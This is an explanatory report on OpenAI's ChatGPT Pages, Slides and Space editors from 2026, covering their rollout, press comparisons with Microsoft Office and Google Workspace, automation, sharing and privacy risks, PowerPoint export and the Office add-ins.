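# ChatGPT Pages and Slides as a competitor to Microsoft Office

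## What OpenAI launched and why it was called a rival to Microsoft Office

OpenAI has built a document editor called Pages and a presentation editor called Slides into ChatGPT, its AI assistant. It announced them on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference in San Francisco. Users can type in them as in any word processor or presentation program, share the result with colleagues, and have ChatGPT do some or all of the writing. Apple already had a word processor called Pages, and Google had a presentation editor called Google Slides. Some of the press instead compared the new editors with Microsoft Office, a more newsworthy comparison because Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and owns part of the company.

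### The products and the plans

Microsoft Office mainly consists of Word for documents, Excel for spreadsheets and PowerPoint for presentations. Companies usually get it through Microsoft 365, a subscription that adds email, storage and the controls an IT department needs. Google's competing subscription, Google Workspace, contains Docs, Sheets, Slides, Gmail and the file storage service Drive. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) compares Workspace with OpenAI's new tools and points out that Google's AI, Gemini, can work across all five.

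ChatGPT began as a program that answers typed questions. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) still defines it as a conversational assistant that helps people think, write and solve problems. But the guide now divides it into Chat, for quick answers, rewrites and short drafts, and ChatGPT Work, for larger tasks that end in something a person can check, such as a brief, an analysis, a deck or a spreadsheet.

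Work is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot only replies. OpenAI has withdrawn an earlier product called ChatGPT agent, and its help page now directs users to Work for long tasks and finished files. A dot is a more permanent agent. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without being asked. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it can keep working between conversations.

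Space is the shared area in ChatGPT that holds pages, decks and uploaded files. In accounts that have Space, it replaces the older Library. A user can also create a separate space for one project and invite other people into it. OpenAI did not change Projects, a separate, older ChatGPT feature for grouping chats, files and instructions.

The features a person can use depend on their ChatGPT plan. Individuals can choose the Free plan, a low-cost plan called Go, Plus at $20 a month, or one of three Pro tiers. The Pro tiers, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, are named for their monthly prices in dollars. Business and Enterprise are for organisations, and OpenAI says their additions include collaboration features, administrator controls and privacy commitments. Business seats are either Standard or Premium, and the difference matters for dots.

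### From July to December

The editors arrived in stages, and different plans got them at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | ChatGPT Work | A week later, the desktop app offered the choice of Chat or Work on all plans |
| 29 September | Space and Pages | Eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users, on the web and in the desktop app |
| 29 September | Dots | Eligible Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 and over; Enterprise as a beta, off by default |
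| 16 October | Slides | Eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise users who already had Space |
| 20 November | Space, with pages and decks | Plus users aged 18 and over, worldwide |

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work first. *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies* (Revell, 2026) described it as a tool that ran on the GPT-5.6 model, automated office tasks and could repeat them in the background on a schedule. It had plugins for Slack, Google Drive, and Microsoft's Teams messaging service and SharePoint file store. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) called it OpenAI's long-awaited "super app". On 16 July, OpenAI (2026) then updated the ChatGPT desktop app for macOS and Windows to make it easier to choose between Chat for quick questions and Work for complete tasks.

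ChatGPT could produce a presentation well before Slides existed, but it had no place to keep working on one. Keverenge describes how people therefore brainstormed in ChatGPT, pasted the text into a document elsewhere, invited coworkers, gathered their comments and returned to the chatbot for another round. ChatGPT did part of the drafting, but the document and the people working on it stayed in Google's or Microsoft's application. Space is OpenAI's attempt to keep both in its own product.

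OpenAI launched Pages on 29 September, but its release notes have no entry for Slides until 16 October. Many accounts wrongly describe both as September products. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a detailed Chinese record of the keynote, listed the collaborative slides as due within weeks. On 6 October, the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы ("Open Systems") reported that a presentation editor would come next.

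The mistake is easy to understand, because when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented Space on stage, the screen behind him showed "Presentations" alongside three headings about pages and dots, without marking it as unfinished. Shipper (2026), an early tester, wrote in *Vibe Check*, published on the day of the conference, that OpenAI was introducing apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides, as though all three were ready. The spreadsheet editor was further off than the slides, and Keverenge listed it as "coming soon", with no date.

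Availability was also more limited than a list of plans suggests. OpenAI wrote "eligible" before nearly every plan name. In Enterprise workspaces, sharing from Space began as a preview that the organisation had to switch on. On phones, people could find, read and share pages at launch but could not create or edit them. Dots had tighter limits than the editors, as OpenAI initially excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI listed no such regional limits for Space, so a Pro subscriber in Paris might have had the document editor without the agent that Altman had just shown working inside it.

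OpenAI began rolling out Slides to the same three groups of plans on 16 October. Users could edit a deck together, present it from ChatGPT, or export it to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides.

Space remained available only to companies and individual Pro subscribers for another month. On Friday 20 November, OpenAI began extending it to Plus users, as Bonifacic (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*. Faisal (2026), citing OpenAI's release notes in *ChatGPT Space Rolls Out to Plus Users Worldwide*, reported that the extension covered all countries but only adults. It lowered the minimum price of access for an individual from about $100 a month to $20. The rollout was still under way on 1 December, when TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026) explained how to get access, so some Plus subscribers may not have had Space at the start of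 December. None of these announcements offered Space to Free or Go users.

### What OpenAI said at DevDay

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which covers more than 20 announcements, describes opening ChatGPT up as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". OpenAI did not present Pages as a new Word. The same sentence of the recap cites an audience of 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure counts all of OpenAI's users, most of whom could not open Space that day, so it is a poor guide to how many people would write a document there.

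The September release notes on Space and Pages cover how to turn a conversation into a page, how to share it and what other people can see. They don't mention Microsoft Office or Google Workspace. PowerPoint appears only in the October entry on Slides, as an export format and a program for opening the finished deck.

Altman went further on stage, but in 赛博禅心's account he still did not challenge Office directly. Dots came first in the keynote, and Altman said they should feel like "magical things that it just does for you". Space came second. Altman argued, roughly, that a dot is closely tied to one person and that person's context and habits, while a team needs somewhere for several people and their dots to work together. He said almost no productivity software was designed for this, and OpenAI wanted to change that too. He also said agents would find the slides still to come easy to read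 and modify.

That claim applies to Office and Google Docs, although neither is named, and there is some evidence for it. Shipper, who had used the new tools for a few days before the launch, found that a dot editing a Google document through its web browser was painfully slow, and that the lag disappeared in a native page. This is one tester's experience, and it compares OpenAI's agent in OpenAI's own product with the same agent in another company's. Google's own Gemini does not have to use a browser to edit Docs. Still, the lag explains why a company that sells agents would want to own the document software as well.

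Microsoft products also featured prominently in the rest of the event. In OpenAI's promotional film for dots, new user data arrives in Microsoft Teams and a dot is already updating the slides for the board. OpenAI said that people would be able to summon ChatGPT inside Teams, and that companies could connect their specialist dots, set up for jobs such as accounting or marketing, to Microsoft's Agent 365. These examples suggest that OpenAI wanted to work inside its partner's products while also offering a substitute for some of them.

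### Office, Google Docs or Notion

The comparison with Microsoft Office predates Pages. Before the launch, the Kenyan site TechTrendsKE reported in *ChatGPT Gains OpenAI Productivity Tools* that OpenAI was developing ways to create and edit slides and data sheets without leaving the chatbot. It called this a direct challenge to the dominance of Microsoft Office and Google Workspace. The report was right about the general direction but wrong about the order. It emphasized slides and spreadsheets, but OpenAI released a document editor first, and at DevDay the spreadsheet editor was still only promised.

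Turkish outlets made the comparison with Microsoft Office the day after the conference. In the headline of *ChatGPT, Microsoft Office’e rakip oluyor* (2026), CHIP Online said that ChatGPT is becoming a rival to Microsoft Office, and in the summary it named Google Workspace as another competitor. The technology news site Webrazzi mentioned only AI-supported office tools in the headline of *OpenAI, ChatGPT Space ile yapay zeka destekli ofis araçlarını tanıttı* (2026), but in the summary it called Space a direct rival to Microsoft's office applications.

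On 30 September, OpenAI offered some paying customers a document editor and file storage. It did not yet offer spreadsheets with formulas or decks that colleagues could edit together in ChatGPT, so calling these products a "direct" rival to Microsoft Office is hard to defend for that date.

The Russian-language article *ChatGPT заступает на территорию офисных пакетов* ("ChatGPT steps onto the territory of office suites"; Открытые системы, 2026) described Pages as a move towards a full suite inside the assistant, but said OpenAI was apparently targeting Notion, a workspace application from Notion Labs. In both Pages and Notion, writers build documents by freely combining blocks such as headings, paragraphs and tables. The article left open whether AI tools could displace Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace at companies where those suites are entrenched. It also noted that Anthropic had recently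 given its assistant Claude a document editor and a presentation generator, and that Microsoft had added Office file creation to Copilot.

English-language coverage was the most divided, and much of it did not mention Office. Shipper came closest to the Turkish view, devoting a section to "the office suite" and concluding that it was meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Shipper wrote the review in Space and found it an easy substitute for a previous document editor, Proof. This was a real but undemanding test of Pages, since a writer of articles needs far less from a word processor than a law firm or a finance department does.

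Some reporters made comparisons with products other than Microsoft Office. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, wrote in Axios that Space combined pieces of Slack, Notion and Google Drive. Keverenge used Google Docs as the comparison in the headline and Google Workspace in the body of the article. At Engadget, Holt (2026), in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*, named no rival in the headline and noted that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*, stayed close to OpenAI's own wording.

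The writers who compared the product to Google's or Notion's were closer to what people could open that autumn. A page is an online document that several people can edit at once, next to a shared file store, a combination that Google Docs and Drive made familiar. The blocks follow Notion's approach. The resemblance to Office was more general. Microsoft has Word for documents and PowerPoint for presentations, and OpenAI now had an editor for each, or would have both in October. "Office suite" was a fair description of where OpenAI was heading, but it was much less informative about whether the product could open an existing document with its formatting intact.

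The comparison with Google continued when Plus subscribers got access. In *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs*, Barlow (2026) tried the product for TechRadar on 24 November and liked it, except that making a presentation required going back to the chat.

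## Pages, the document editor in ChatGPT

Pages is OpenAI's second document editor. The first, Canvas, came out in 2024. It opened next to the chat when a user typed "use canvas", or automatically when the task seemed to call for it. It had shortcuts for changing a text's length, setting its reading level anywhere from kindergarten to graduate school, and adding emojis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out Canvas, its newest ChatGPT interface*. Programmers could also use it to review and debug code.

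OpenAI's *Canvas* (2025), a training page for workplaces, describes an editing space for "you and ChatGPT". Pages mainly adds collaboration with other people. OpenAI's help centre now lists no article on Canvas among its ChatGPT guides, though it has one on writing blocks, which let a user edit a draft. Microsoft has a similarly named product, Copilot Pages, for editing and sharing text with its own assistant.

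### Making and editing a page

A page can begin as a conversation, a template or a blank document. To continue work already under way in a chat, the user asks ChatGPT to turn the conversation into a page. 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具*, written for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that ChatGPT first asks what the user needs and then drafts the text on screen.

To use a template, the user opens Space from the left-hand menu, clicks the plus sign and picks one. The same menu accepts spreadsheets, images and web links, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布向ChatGPT Plus用户开放Spaces协作空间，支持多人共同编辑* (2026), so users can keep source material in the same space as the page. OpenAI also has a plugin, in beta on macOS, that listens to a meeting, saves a summary with action items in Space and deletes the audio. The user can then ask ChatGPT to update a project plan from the summary.

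A page can contain text organised with headings, bullet points and tables, as well as images, charts, files and interactive elements such as dashboards. According to 凤凰网, one use OpenAI suggests for Plus subscribers is making study material with 3D visualisations and self-test questions. ChatGPT makes elements such as charts and quizzes on request, so users don't have to know how to build them.

Writers can edit a page by hand or ask ChatGPT to make changes, such as shortening a paragraph on the budget. Colleagues can type on the page at the same time or leave comments.

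Unlike comments in an ordinary word processor, comments in Pages can also give instructions to an agent. A colleague who writes "is this still the September figure?" is asking the other people on the page. If the comment mentions ChatGPT or a dot, the agent can change the text or carry out the next step, including one outside the page, such as drafting an email to the supplier whose price has changed. In late November, most Plus subscribers could not yet use dots in Space, so they had to address such comments to ChatGPT.

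Each collaborator works with their own ChatGPT. This protects privacy, but two people can make the same request on the same page and get different results, because ChatGPT may draw on different memories and connected apps for each. One person's answer may come from a file that the other cannot open. A team that cares where its figures come from can ask ChatGPT to put a link to the source on the page.

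### How a page can update itself

OpenAI announced in September that users could set a page to update from connected tools. 杨 gave two of the company's examples, a to-do list that changes with the latest work and a product team's tracking table that follows a connected data source. But the setting, called "Keep updated", was missing at launch, as Keverenge pointed out the next day. OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October have no entry for it. By 21 November the press was describing it as available. *ChatGPT just got a massive upgrade* (Caswell, 2026) listed self-updating documents among the features Plus subscribers were getting.

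A page of this kind needs an automation, which consists of an instruction, one or more sources to read, and a trigger. OpenAI calls its automations scheduled tasks, even when an event triggers them instead of a schedule. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives the rules for both kinds.

| | Task on a schedule | Task started by an event |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A time the user chooses | A new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel, or activity on a pull request (a proposed code change) in GitHub |
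| How often it can run on a paid plan | Once an hour at most | Up to 30 times an hour, counting all of a user's event-triggered tasks together |
| Conditions | The user must have connected any app it reads | As for a schedule. In Slack, someone must also add @ChatGPT to the channel, and in Enterprise an administrator must allow such tasks |

A Plus user can have five tasks active at once, a Business user ten, and a Pro or Enterprise user fifteen. The guide does not mention pages, so these limits may not all apply to "Keep updated". 凤凰网 reports that Space works with scheduled tasks. This gives users a second way to keep a page current, under rules OpenAI has published.

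OpenAI focuses most of its advice about review on the period before an automation starts. For a task triggered by an event, it tells users to check the app and account, the event, any conditions and the instructions before relying on the task. OpenAI's tutorial *Scheduled tasks* adds a trial run in its example of a job that prepares briefs for the day's meetings. The user first runs the job once, asking ChatGPT to link to the original emails and calendar events, flag any missing details, and let the user review the briefs before it does anything else. The user adds the schedule only after this run, with an instruction not to send messages or change events.

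This advice is good but covers only the first run. If a page updates every week, someone needs to read it every week, and users have to open the Scheduled page in ChatGPT to review the results there.

### A weekly status page, and how it goes wrong

Suppose a team of eight is rebuilding a company's online shop. The team discusses the work in a Slack channel and tracks it in a Google Sheet that lists each task's owner, due date and status. The team lead wants a page that shows every Friday what is finished, what is late and what is blocking progress.

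The lead connects Slack and Google Drive to ChatGPT and asks for a first version. ChatGPT should take progress and blockers from the week's messages, take dates and statuses from the tracker, link every line to its message or row, and mark anything missing. The lead checks the result against both sources, corrects the instructions if needed, and schedules them to run on Fridays at 2 p.m.

An event trigger would suit this job less well. Events in Google Sheets can't start a task, so changing a due date there would not trigger a run. A trigger on the Slack channel could start a new run for every message, even unrelated ones.

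A stale source is likely to be the first problem. Suppose a developer finishes the payment form on Tuesday and announces it in the channel, but leaves the tracker row at "in progress". If the instructions give the tracker priority, the page will list the finished work as late on Friday. It would be safer to have ChatGPT show both statuses and name the person who can confirm which is correct.

The page can also go stale, even if its sources are accurate. A task may pause when it is inactive, when it is waiting for an approval, or when the user archives or deletes its chat. If the lead tidies up old chats on Thursday, the Friday update may not happen, and readers could mistake last week's page for this week's. The easiest safeguard is a line at the top with the date of the last update. If the tracker is a file uploaded to a ChatGPT project, a task created in that project cannot read it.

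A misread message is harder to spot. For example, someone might write in the channel, "Checkout is done on my side, legal still has to look at the returns text." A summary that keeps only the first half would list checkout as done. The sentence on the page reads well and links to a real message, so only a reader who follows the link will see the problem.

When a shared page updates itself, people can read the changes before anyone has reviewed them. The lead may plan to read the page at four, but the head of the department could open it at ten past two and tell the board that checkout is finished. With a report in a Word file, the person sending it has a chance to read it first. ChatGPT's approval step may not catch unreviewed changes to a page. OpenAI says that approval may be necessary for an action that sends a message or changes external data, but a page in Space is probably not external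 data. The same automation might therefore ask before posting the summary to Slack but rewrite the page without asking. The lead could avoid this by having ChatGPT write to a private page first, then copying the text to the shared page after reading it.

Maintaining the automation is a separate problem, because in this example it belongs to the lead and depends on the lead's account. If the lead shares it by link, each colleague gets a snapshot of the instructions and can schedule a separate copy. Later changes to the original do not carry over to those copies, so the team could end up with several versions of its Friday update.

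OpenAI addresses this with team tasks, which colleagues maintain together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give almost the same example, a weekly project update with progress, blockers and next steps, although ChatGPT posts it to a Slack channel instead of a page. Teammates with the right permissions can review the results and change the instructions, so the update can continue while the lead is on holiday. An administrator must first set up the connections to the company's tools. A team owner can then switch on the eligible ones for everyone, so eight people don't each have to connect the same account.

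### Sharing, and what collaborators can see

Three weeks before Space appeared, OpenAI introduced sharing in the older Library. A file's owner could share it with specific people or the whole workspace, and give each person Viewer or Editor access. Pages follow the sharing settings of Space, which presumably kept these two levels. A file uploaded to someone else's shared folder in Library belonged to the folder's owner, and if the owner later removed the uploader from the folder, the uploader lost access to the file.

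In Enterprise workspaces, colleagues can also add people to a team once and then share a page or a whole space with all of them. Joining a team does not share anyone's personal chats or app connections.

Pages are harder to share with people outside the company. 凤凰网, citing OpenAI's help pages, reported that there are no public links and that a recipient needs permission to open the page and must sign in to a paid account that has Space. A consultant therefore cannot share a page with a client who uses only the free version of ChatGPT. This hardly matters to a company that writes mainly for its own staff, but it rules out much of the work of a law firm or an advertising agency, unless the text ends up in another format.

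According to OpenAI's release notes, collaborators on a page cannot see each other's private chats or memory, the details that ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations. They can see everything on the page, including anything that came from those chats or memory.

A finance manager might share a budget page with twelve people and ask ChatGPT to explain on the page why staff costs rose. The salaries are in a Google Drive spreadsheet that only three managers can open. ChatGPT reads it through the finance manager's Drive account, which has permission to open it, and adds a table with five names and salaries to the page. All twelve people can now see those salaries, even though most of them cannot open the spreadsheet.

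Google's restriction applies to the file, so nobody has broken a permission by having a copy of the table in another company's product. If the restriction were tightened in Drive afterwards, the table would stay on the page until the manager deleted it. People can also paste confidential figures into a Google or Word document, but they have normally looked at what they paste, whereas ChatGPT can add a table as part of a longer answer, on a page that colleagues already have open.

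Automations increase the risk because they repeat the copying without anyone present. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that what an app can reach depends on the connected account and its permissions. A team task may use one account for the whole team. If that account can open material that some teammates cannot, the weekly update may show it to them. The safest account to connect is one that can read only what every reader of the page may see.

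When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also share relevant parts of the conversation with that app, along with relevant memories if the user has Memory switched on and permits it. Two articles in OpenAI's help centre cover pages specifically. *Getting started with Space in ChatGPT* explains how to create and organise them, and *ChatGPT Space: sharing, data, and controls* explains how to manage access and how Memory and model training settings apply to shared content. A team should check how those settings apply before it puts a client's material on a page.

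### How a page differs from a Word file

A page is part of Space, and OpenAI names no export format for it in the release notes, though it names three for ChatGPT Slides. A Word document, by contrast, is a file that its owner can email, store on a laptop, or open in another company's word processor.

Users can still copy the text, or ask ChatGPT Work to make a separate document from the same material. With Google Drive connected, Work can create a native Google Docs file if the plan and settings allow it, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*. Someone would have to check the converted document, since interactive elements are unlikely to carry over and a self-updating table would presumably become a fixed table of that day's figures.

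Word is designed to lay out text on sheets of paper, with margins, page numbers, footnotes and running headers. Courts, publishers and government offices often prescribe these details, including the line spacing. Pages arranges blocks down a screen, which is more convenient for a project plan that nobody will print, and a page can also include a dashboard. OpenAI has not described any tools in Pages for preparing a document for print.

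Tracked changes matter more to many companies. In Word, an editor can turn on a mode that records who made each insertion and deletion, and the author then accepts or rejects them one at a time. Two sides negotiating a contract work this way because each needs to see everything the other changed. OpenAI has described comments and direct editing for Pages. Comments let people discuss a sentence, but they do not show that someone altered it. Tracked changes are arguably needed more in Pages than in Word, since ChatGPT can rewrite several sections after a single request.

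Word's desktop application works without an internet connection. OpenAI has not described an offline mode for Pages in the release notes. Even if users could type in Pages offline, ChatGPT could not revise the text or refresh it from Slack until they reconnected, because its models run on OpenAI's servers.

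## Slides, the presentation editor in ChatGPT

Users can export decks, which makes them easier to move out of ChatGPT than pages. A team can therefore prepare a presentation in Space and send it to a client who has never used ChatGPT. However, the exported file is a separate copy, which is likely to cause most of the practical problems with Slides.

Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Slides* (2026), a guide written partly for non-profit organisations, found no separate charge for the editor, which comes with an eligible plan. The guide draws on OpenAI's help article "Creating and collaborating on slides in ChatGPT".

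### Starting a deck

Users can start a deck in ChatGPT Work or in Space. In Work, they describe the topic, the audience and the content, and can attach files or build on an existing conversation. ChatGPT then makes a deck, which opens in Space for editing. To start in Space instead, they choose Create, then Slide, and begin with a blank slide or a template.

A user who asks Work only for "a presentation" may get one that opens in another editor, because Work can also make native Google Slides when the user has connected the right Google app. OpenAI tells users to ask for a presentation "in Space", and *ChatGPT Slides is finally here* (Gangwar, 2026) suggests asking ChatGPT to "create ChatGPT slides" from a file or conversation.

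Barlow complained in TechRadar that making a presentation meant going back to the chat, which seems to contradict the Create menu that Digital Matters described in October. The menu may not have reached every Plus account. Both reports could also be right, because the menu offers a blank slide or a template, while OpenAI directs people to Work if they want ChatGPT to build the deck. Either way, going back to the chat takes little time, though OpenAI meant Space to make such switching unnecessary.

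ChatGPT can build a deck from a conversation, files or an outline. An outline gives the user the most control over the argument, because it fixes the order of the slides before ChatGPT designs any of them. With a long conversation or a folder of files, ChatGPT also has to select the material, so the user needs to check what it left out as well as the slides.

Suppose the lead of the online-shop project now has ten minutes with the board and wants eight slides. The lead has a recording of the last team meeting, which ChatGPT can transcribe on a paid plan. OpenAI's *Creating slides and docs* gives a similar example, in which ChatGPT turns the transcript of a weekly meeting into a visual summary for a company's leadership. The example uses Google Docs and Google Slides, but the method would suit ChatGPT Slides too. The user attaches the transcript, describes the result, says what needs checking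 before delivery, and has ChatGPT write a document first. Once the document has been corrected, ChatGPT turns it into slides.

The extra step is worthwhile because mistakes are easier to find in a page of prose than in a finished deck. If ChatGPT has again listed checkout as done before it is, the lead can correct one sentence on the page. In the deck, the same mistake might appear in a headline, a progress chart and the closing slide.

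### Making the deck look like the company's

A user can share an example deck to guide the style and layout. In its guide to Work, OpenAI calls this a reference file when it serves a single request. A template is for repeated use and combines an example file with instructions and an expected output. For the board meeting, the lead could attach last quarter's deck. A department that reports every month would do better with a template, since otherwise each author has to find a suitable example and explain again how to use it.

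Teams can build templates with a tool called template-creator and share them by adding them to the team's plugins, according to Digital Matters. Gangwar also mentions several built-in templates, which may be enough for a school talk or an internal update. Companies usually have stricter requirements, such as a required typeface, a fixed logo position and approved chart colours.

The font menu in the web version of Slides shows the fonts available to the browser, while the desktop app can also use fonts on the user's computer. A designer with the company font installed could therefore prepare a deck in the desktop app that looks different when a colleague opens it on the web. A substitute font is often slightly wider or narrower, and a wider one can push the last word of a headline onto a second line, or the second line into the chart below it.

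### Editing and presenting

Users can change text, images, shapes, tables and charts by hand. They can add their own pictures or have ChatGPT generate new ones. To have ChatGPT change one part of a slide, they select that part, choose "Request edits" and describe what they want. They use a separate prompt bar to request changes across the whole deck.

The choice between editing a selection and using the prompt bar affects how much someone has to check afterwards. If the lead selects a text box and asks for a shorter version, the result is easy to compare with the original. A request in the prompt bar to "make this more suitable for the board" could change the order, headlines and level of detail on all eight slides. The lead may want that on Monday, but a selected edit is much safer an hour before the meeting.

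Updating a chart from new data, one of the examples in OpenAI's help article, can leave outdated claims elsewhere in the deck. If the shop's trial version converted 3.1% of visitors into buyers in the first count and 2.7% in the corrected one, ChatGPT may redraw the bar correctly but leave a headline two slides later that reads "Conversion passes 3%". The lead should ask ChatGPT to list every place that uses the old figure, and check each one before approving any changes.

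Several people can edit a deck at once and leave comments, as they can on a page. Gangwar adds that users can ask ChatGPT to adjust the presentation based on the team's feedback. This could save tedious work when many comments ask for shorter titles or a consistent date format. It helps less when the comments conflict. If the finance manager wants the cost table removed and the department head wants it enlarged, someone has to decide before ChatGPT edits the slide.

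Digital Matters advises teams to check that their Windows PCs can run collaborative Slides before staff rely on it. The guide also reported in October that Space was still "coming soon" for Business and Enterprise workspaces with data stored in Canada or the United Arab Emirates, so some otherwise eligible organisations could not use Slides at all.

The user can present a finished deck directly from ChatGPT, so the audience sees the latest version without the usual last-minute export. In its October entry on Slides, OpenAI doesn't mention speaker notes, animations or a presenter's view, the screen where a speaker sees the notes and the next slide. Anyone who depends on these should test them well before the meeting. A PDF saved on the laptop is a sensible precaution against a poor connection.

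### What happens when a deck leaves ChatGPT

PowerPoint export matters because so many offices already use PowerPoint. Warnock (2026), in *The slide who loved me*, cites estimates that PowerPoint had 95% of the market by 2003 and that it now has more than 600 million professional users. The second estimate comes from think-cell, which sells a PowerPoint plug-in and so has a commercial interest in a high number. Even if the true number were much smaller, most business recipients could open a PowerPoint file, while only some have a ChatGPT plan with Space.

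The available routes depend on whether the user has opened the deck on the web or in the desktop app.

| Route | Where it is available | What the user can do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Export to PowerPoint | Web | Continue editing in PowerPoint |
| Export to Google Slides | Web | Continue editing in Google Slides |
| Export to PDF | Web | Read, print or send a fixed version |
| Open in PowerPoint or Keynote | Desktop app, if the computer has that program | Continue in PowerPoint or in Keynote, Apple's presentation program |

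The live deck stays in Space after an export to PowerPoint, and OpenAI describes no link that would carry changes back from the exported file. Suppose the lead exports the board presentation on Wednesday and sends the file to the finance director, who corrects two costs. On Thursday a colleague changes the launch date in Space. Each deck now has changes the other lacks, and the lead has to combine them by hand or ask ChatGPT to do it.

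Teams can avoid this by choosing one place for the final edits. They could finish everything in Space and export only for distribution, or export once and then treat the PowerPoint file as the master copy. The second option suits a company whose lawyers, finance staff or clients will all edit in PowerPoint, but the team loses the shared editing that distinguishes Slides from ChatGPT's older file generation.

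It is harder to establish how much of an exported deck remains editable, because OpenAI promises export to PowerPoint but doesn't specify in its announcement how each kind of object is converted. A PowerPoint file can contain text boxes, shapes, tables and charts as separate objects. A native PowerPoint chart also contains its data, so a user can change 3.1 to 2.7 and the bar will shrink. If the exporter turns that chart into a picture, it will look the same on screen, but nobody will be able to update it.

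Company templates are another weak point, and Digital Matters recommends checking how well a brand template carries over on export. PowerPoint keeps shared design in a slide master, a hidden model slide that controls fonts, colours, logos and the position of titles. Replacing the logo on the master updates every slide based on it. An exported deck could look right but have the logo pasted on each slide as a separate picture. The problem might go unnoticed until the logo changed and someone had to replace every copy by hand.

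A short trial would answer most of these questions for a particular company. The test deck should use the company's own template and include a table, a chart, several grouped shapes and a slide with a long title in the company font. A colleague should then open the exported deck on another computer, edit the chart's data and change the title font in the slide master. If the chart updates and every title changes font, ordinary editing will probably work. Comments and any speaker notes need a separate check. The PDF needs only a visual check, because it is meant for reading.

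Google users can avoid exporting by asking Work for a native Google Slides presentation, which is created where the team will keep it. People with an existing PowerPoint deck can use ChatGPT in a side panel in PowerPoint. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* describes this tool as "preserving editable slide structure". Both options make more sense than ChatGPT Slides when the recipients have already chosen which program to use.

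### How good the decks are

The early coverage describes the features much better than the quality. Gangwar reported OpenAI's announcement but did not test the product. Digital Matters recommends Slides for first drafts of board updates, donor presentations and event slides, especially when the source material is already in ChatGPT. That use is reasonable because someone will revise a first draft anyway, but the advice is based largely on OpenAI's documentation. Barlow did try the product, but the complaint about returning to the chat concerns the workflow and does not establish whether the slides were accurate or well designed.

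The most impressive account of an AI-assisted deck involves a different product. Tobias Haefele, chief executive of the consultancy Riplo, showed Warnock 50 dense slides for a private-equity firm that was deciding whether to buy a company. They covered the target's competitive position, how well its software could withstand rivals, and revenue estimates up to 2030. Riplo's team finished the analysis within three days of getting access to the target's documents. Haefele estimated that a year earlier a large team would have needed two to four weeks. When the client asked for some numbers to be recalculated, the changes took 25 minutes.

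These are Haefele's own estimates about a service that Riplo sells, and the article gives no independent score for the deck. Riplo also built its own software and has three engineers working alongside its four consultants. An office worker with ChatGPT Slides has neither that software nor a consultant checking the revenue model. The example makes it plausible that AI can shorten serious presentation work by weeks, but it is weak evidence of what Slides will produce from a folder of files and one request.

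Much of Riplo's saving presumably came from the analysis behind the slides. In ChatGPT, Work has to read the sources and get the numbers right, and Slides then has to present them in a form that people can edit. A mistake in the numbers is worse than poor design, since a board is less likely to question an attractive chart, even if it shows the wrong quarter.

OpenAI's announcement of Slides includes no quality score and no comparison with Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini or Claude. A useful comparison would give all four the same documents, company template and request. People who know the subject would judge the decks without knowing which product made them, count factual errors separately from design faults, and record how long each deck took to correct. They would also have to open the decks in PowerPoint, because a product with a strong model can still export charts as pictures, which a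 test of the model alone would miss.

Any such result would also become outdated quickly. Ten days after releasing Slides, OpenAI began adding GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for tasks including writing and visual reasoning, to Work. A company that rejected the decks Slides made in mid-October might get different ones from the same request in December, although a better model alone would not fix a faulty export.

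## ChatGPT inside Microsoft's and Google's own applications

The ChatGPT side panel in PowerPoint is an add-in, a program that runs inside another application, so ChatGPT edits the file in place. The same add-in also works in Excel and Word, and a separate one works in Google Sheets. The Word version came out on 17 September 2026, twelve days before OpenAI announced its own competing document editor at DevDay.

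### What the add-ins can read and change

ChatGPT came to spreadsheets first. Android Authority's *Tired of creating and editing spreadsheets?* (2026) reported on 6 May that OpenAI was bringing it to Excel and Google Sheets. A PowerPoint beta followed the same month, and Windows Report's *ChatGPT Now Works Directly Inside Microsoft PowerPoint, Thanks to New Add-In* said Free users would get it as well as companies. OpenAI's Microsoft Marketplace listing now describes the Excel, PowerPoint and Word versions as generally available on every plan from Free to Enterprise.

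| Application | What ChatGPT can work on | Limits OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| Excel and Google Sheets | Formulas, values and formatting across several sheets | May not fully support macros, the small programs stored in some workbooks |
| PowerPoint | Single slides or a whole deck, and sometimes speaker notes | May not support editing of native charts, animations, complex templates or custom fonts |
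| Word | The open document or a selected passage, including headings and numbering | Cannot read other files on the computer; complex tables and charts may need fixing by hand |

The add-in is probably most useful in Excel, where the cause of a mistake can be several sheets away from the cell that shows it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* suggests asking ChatGPT to explain the error in cell B145 and the chain of formulas behind it, or to create a new sheet comparing a base case with a better and a worse one. OpenAI advises users to say which sheets ChatGPT may change and to ask for a list of the changes afterwards.

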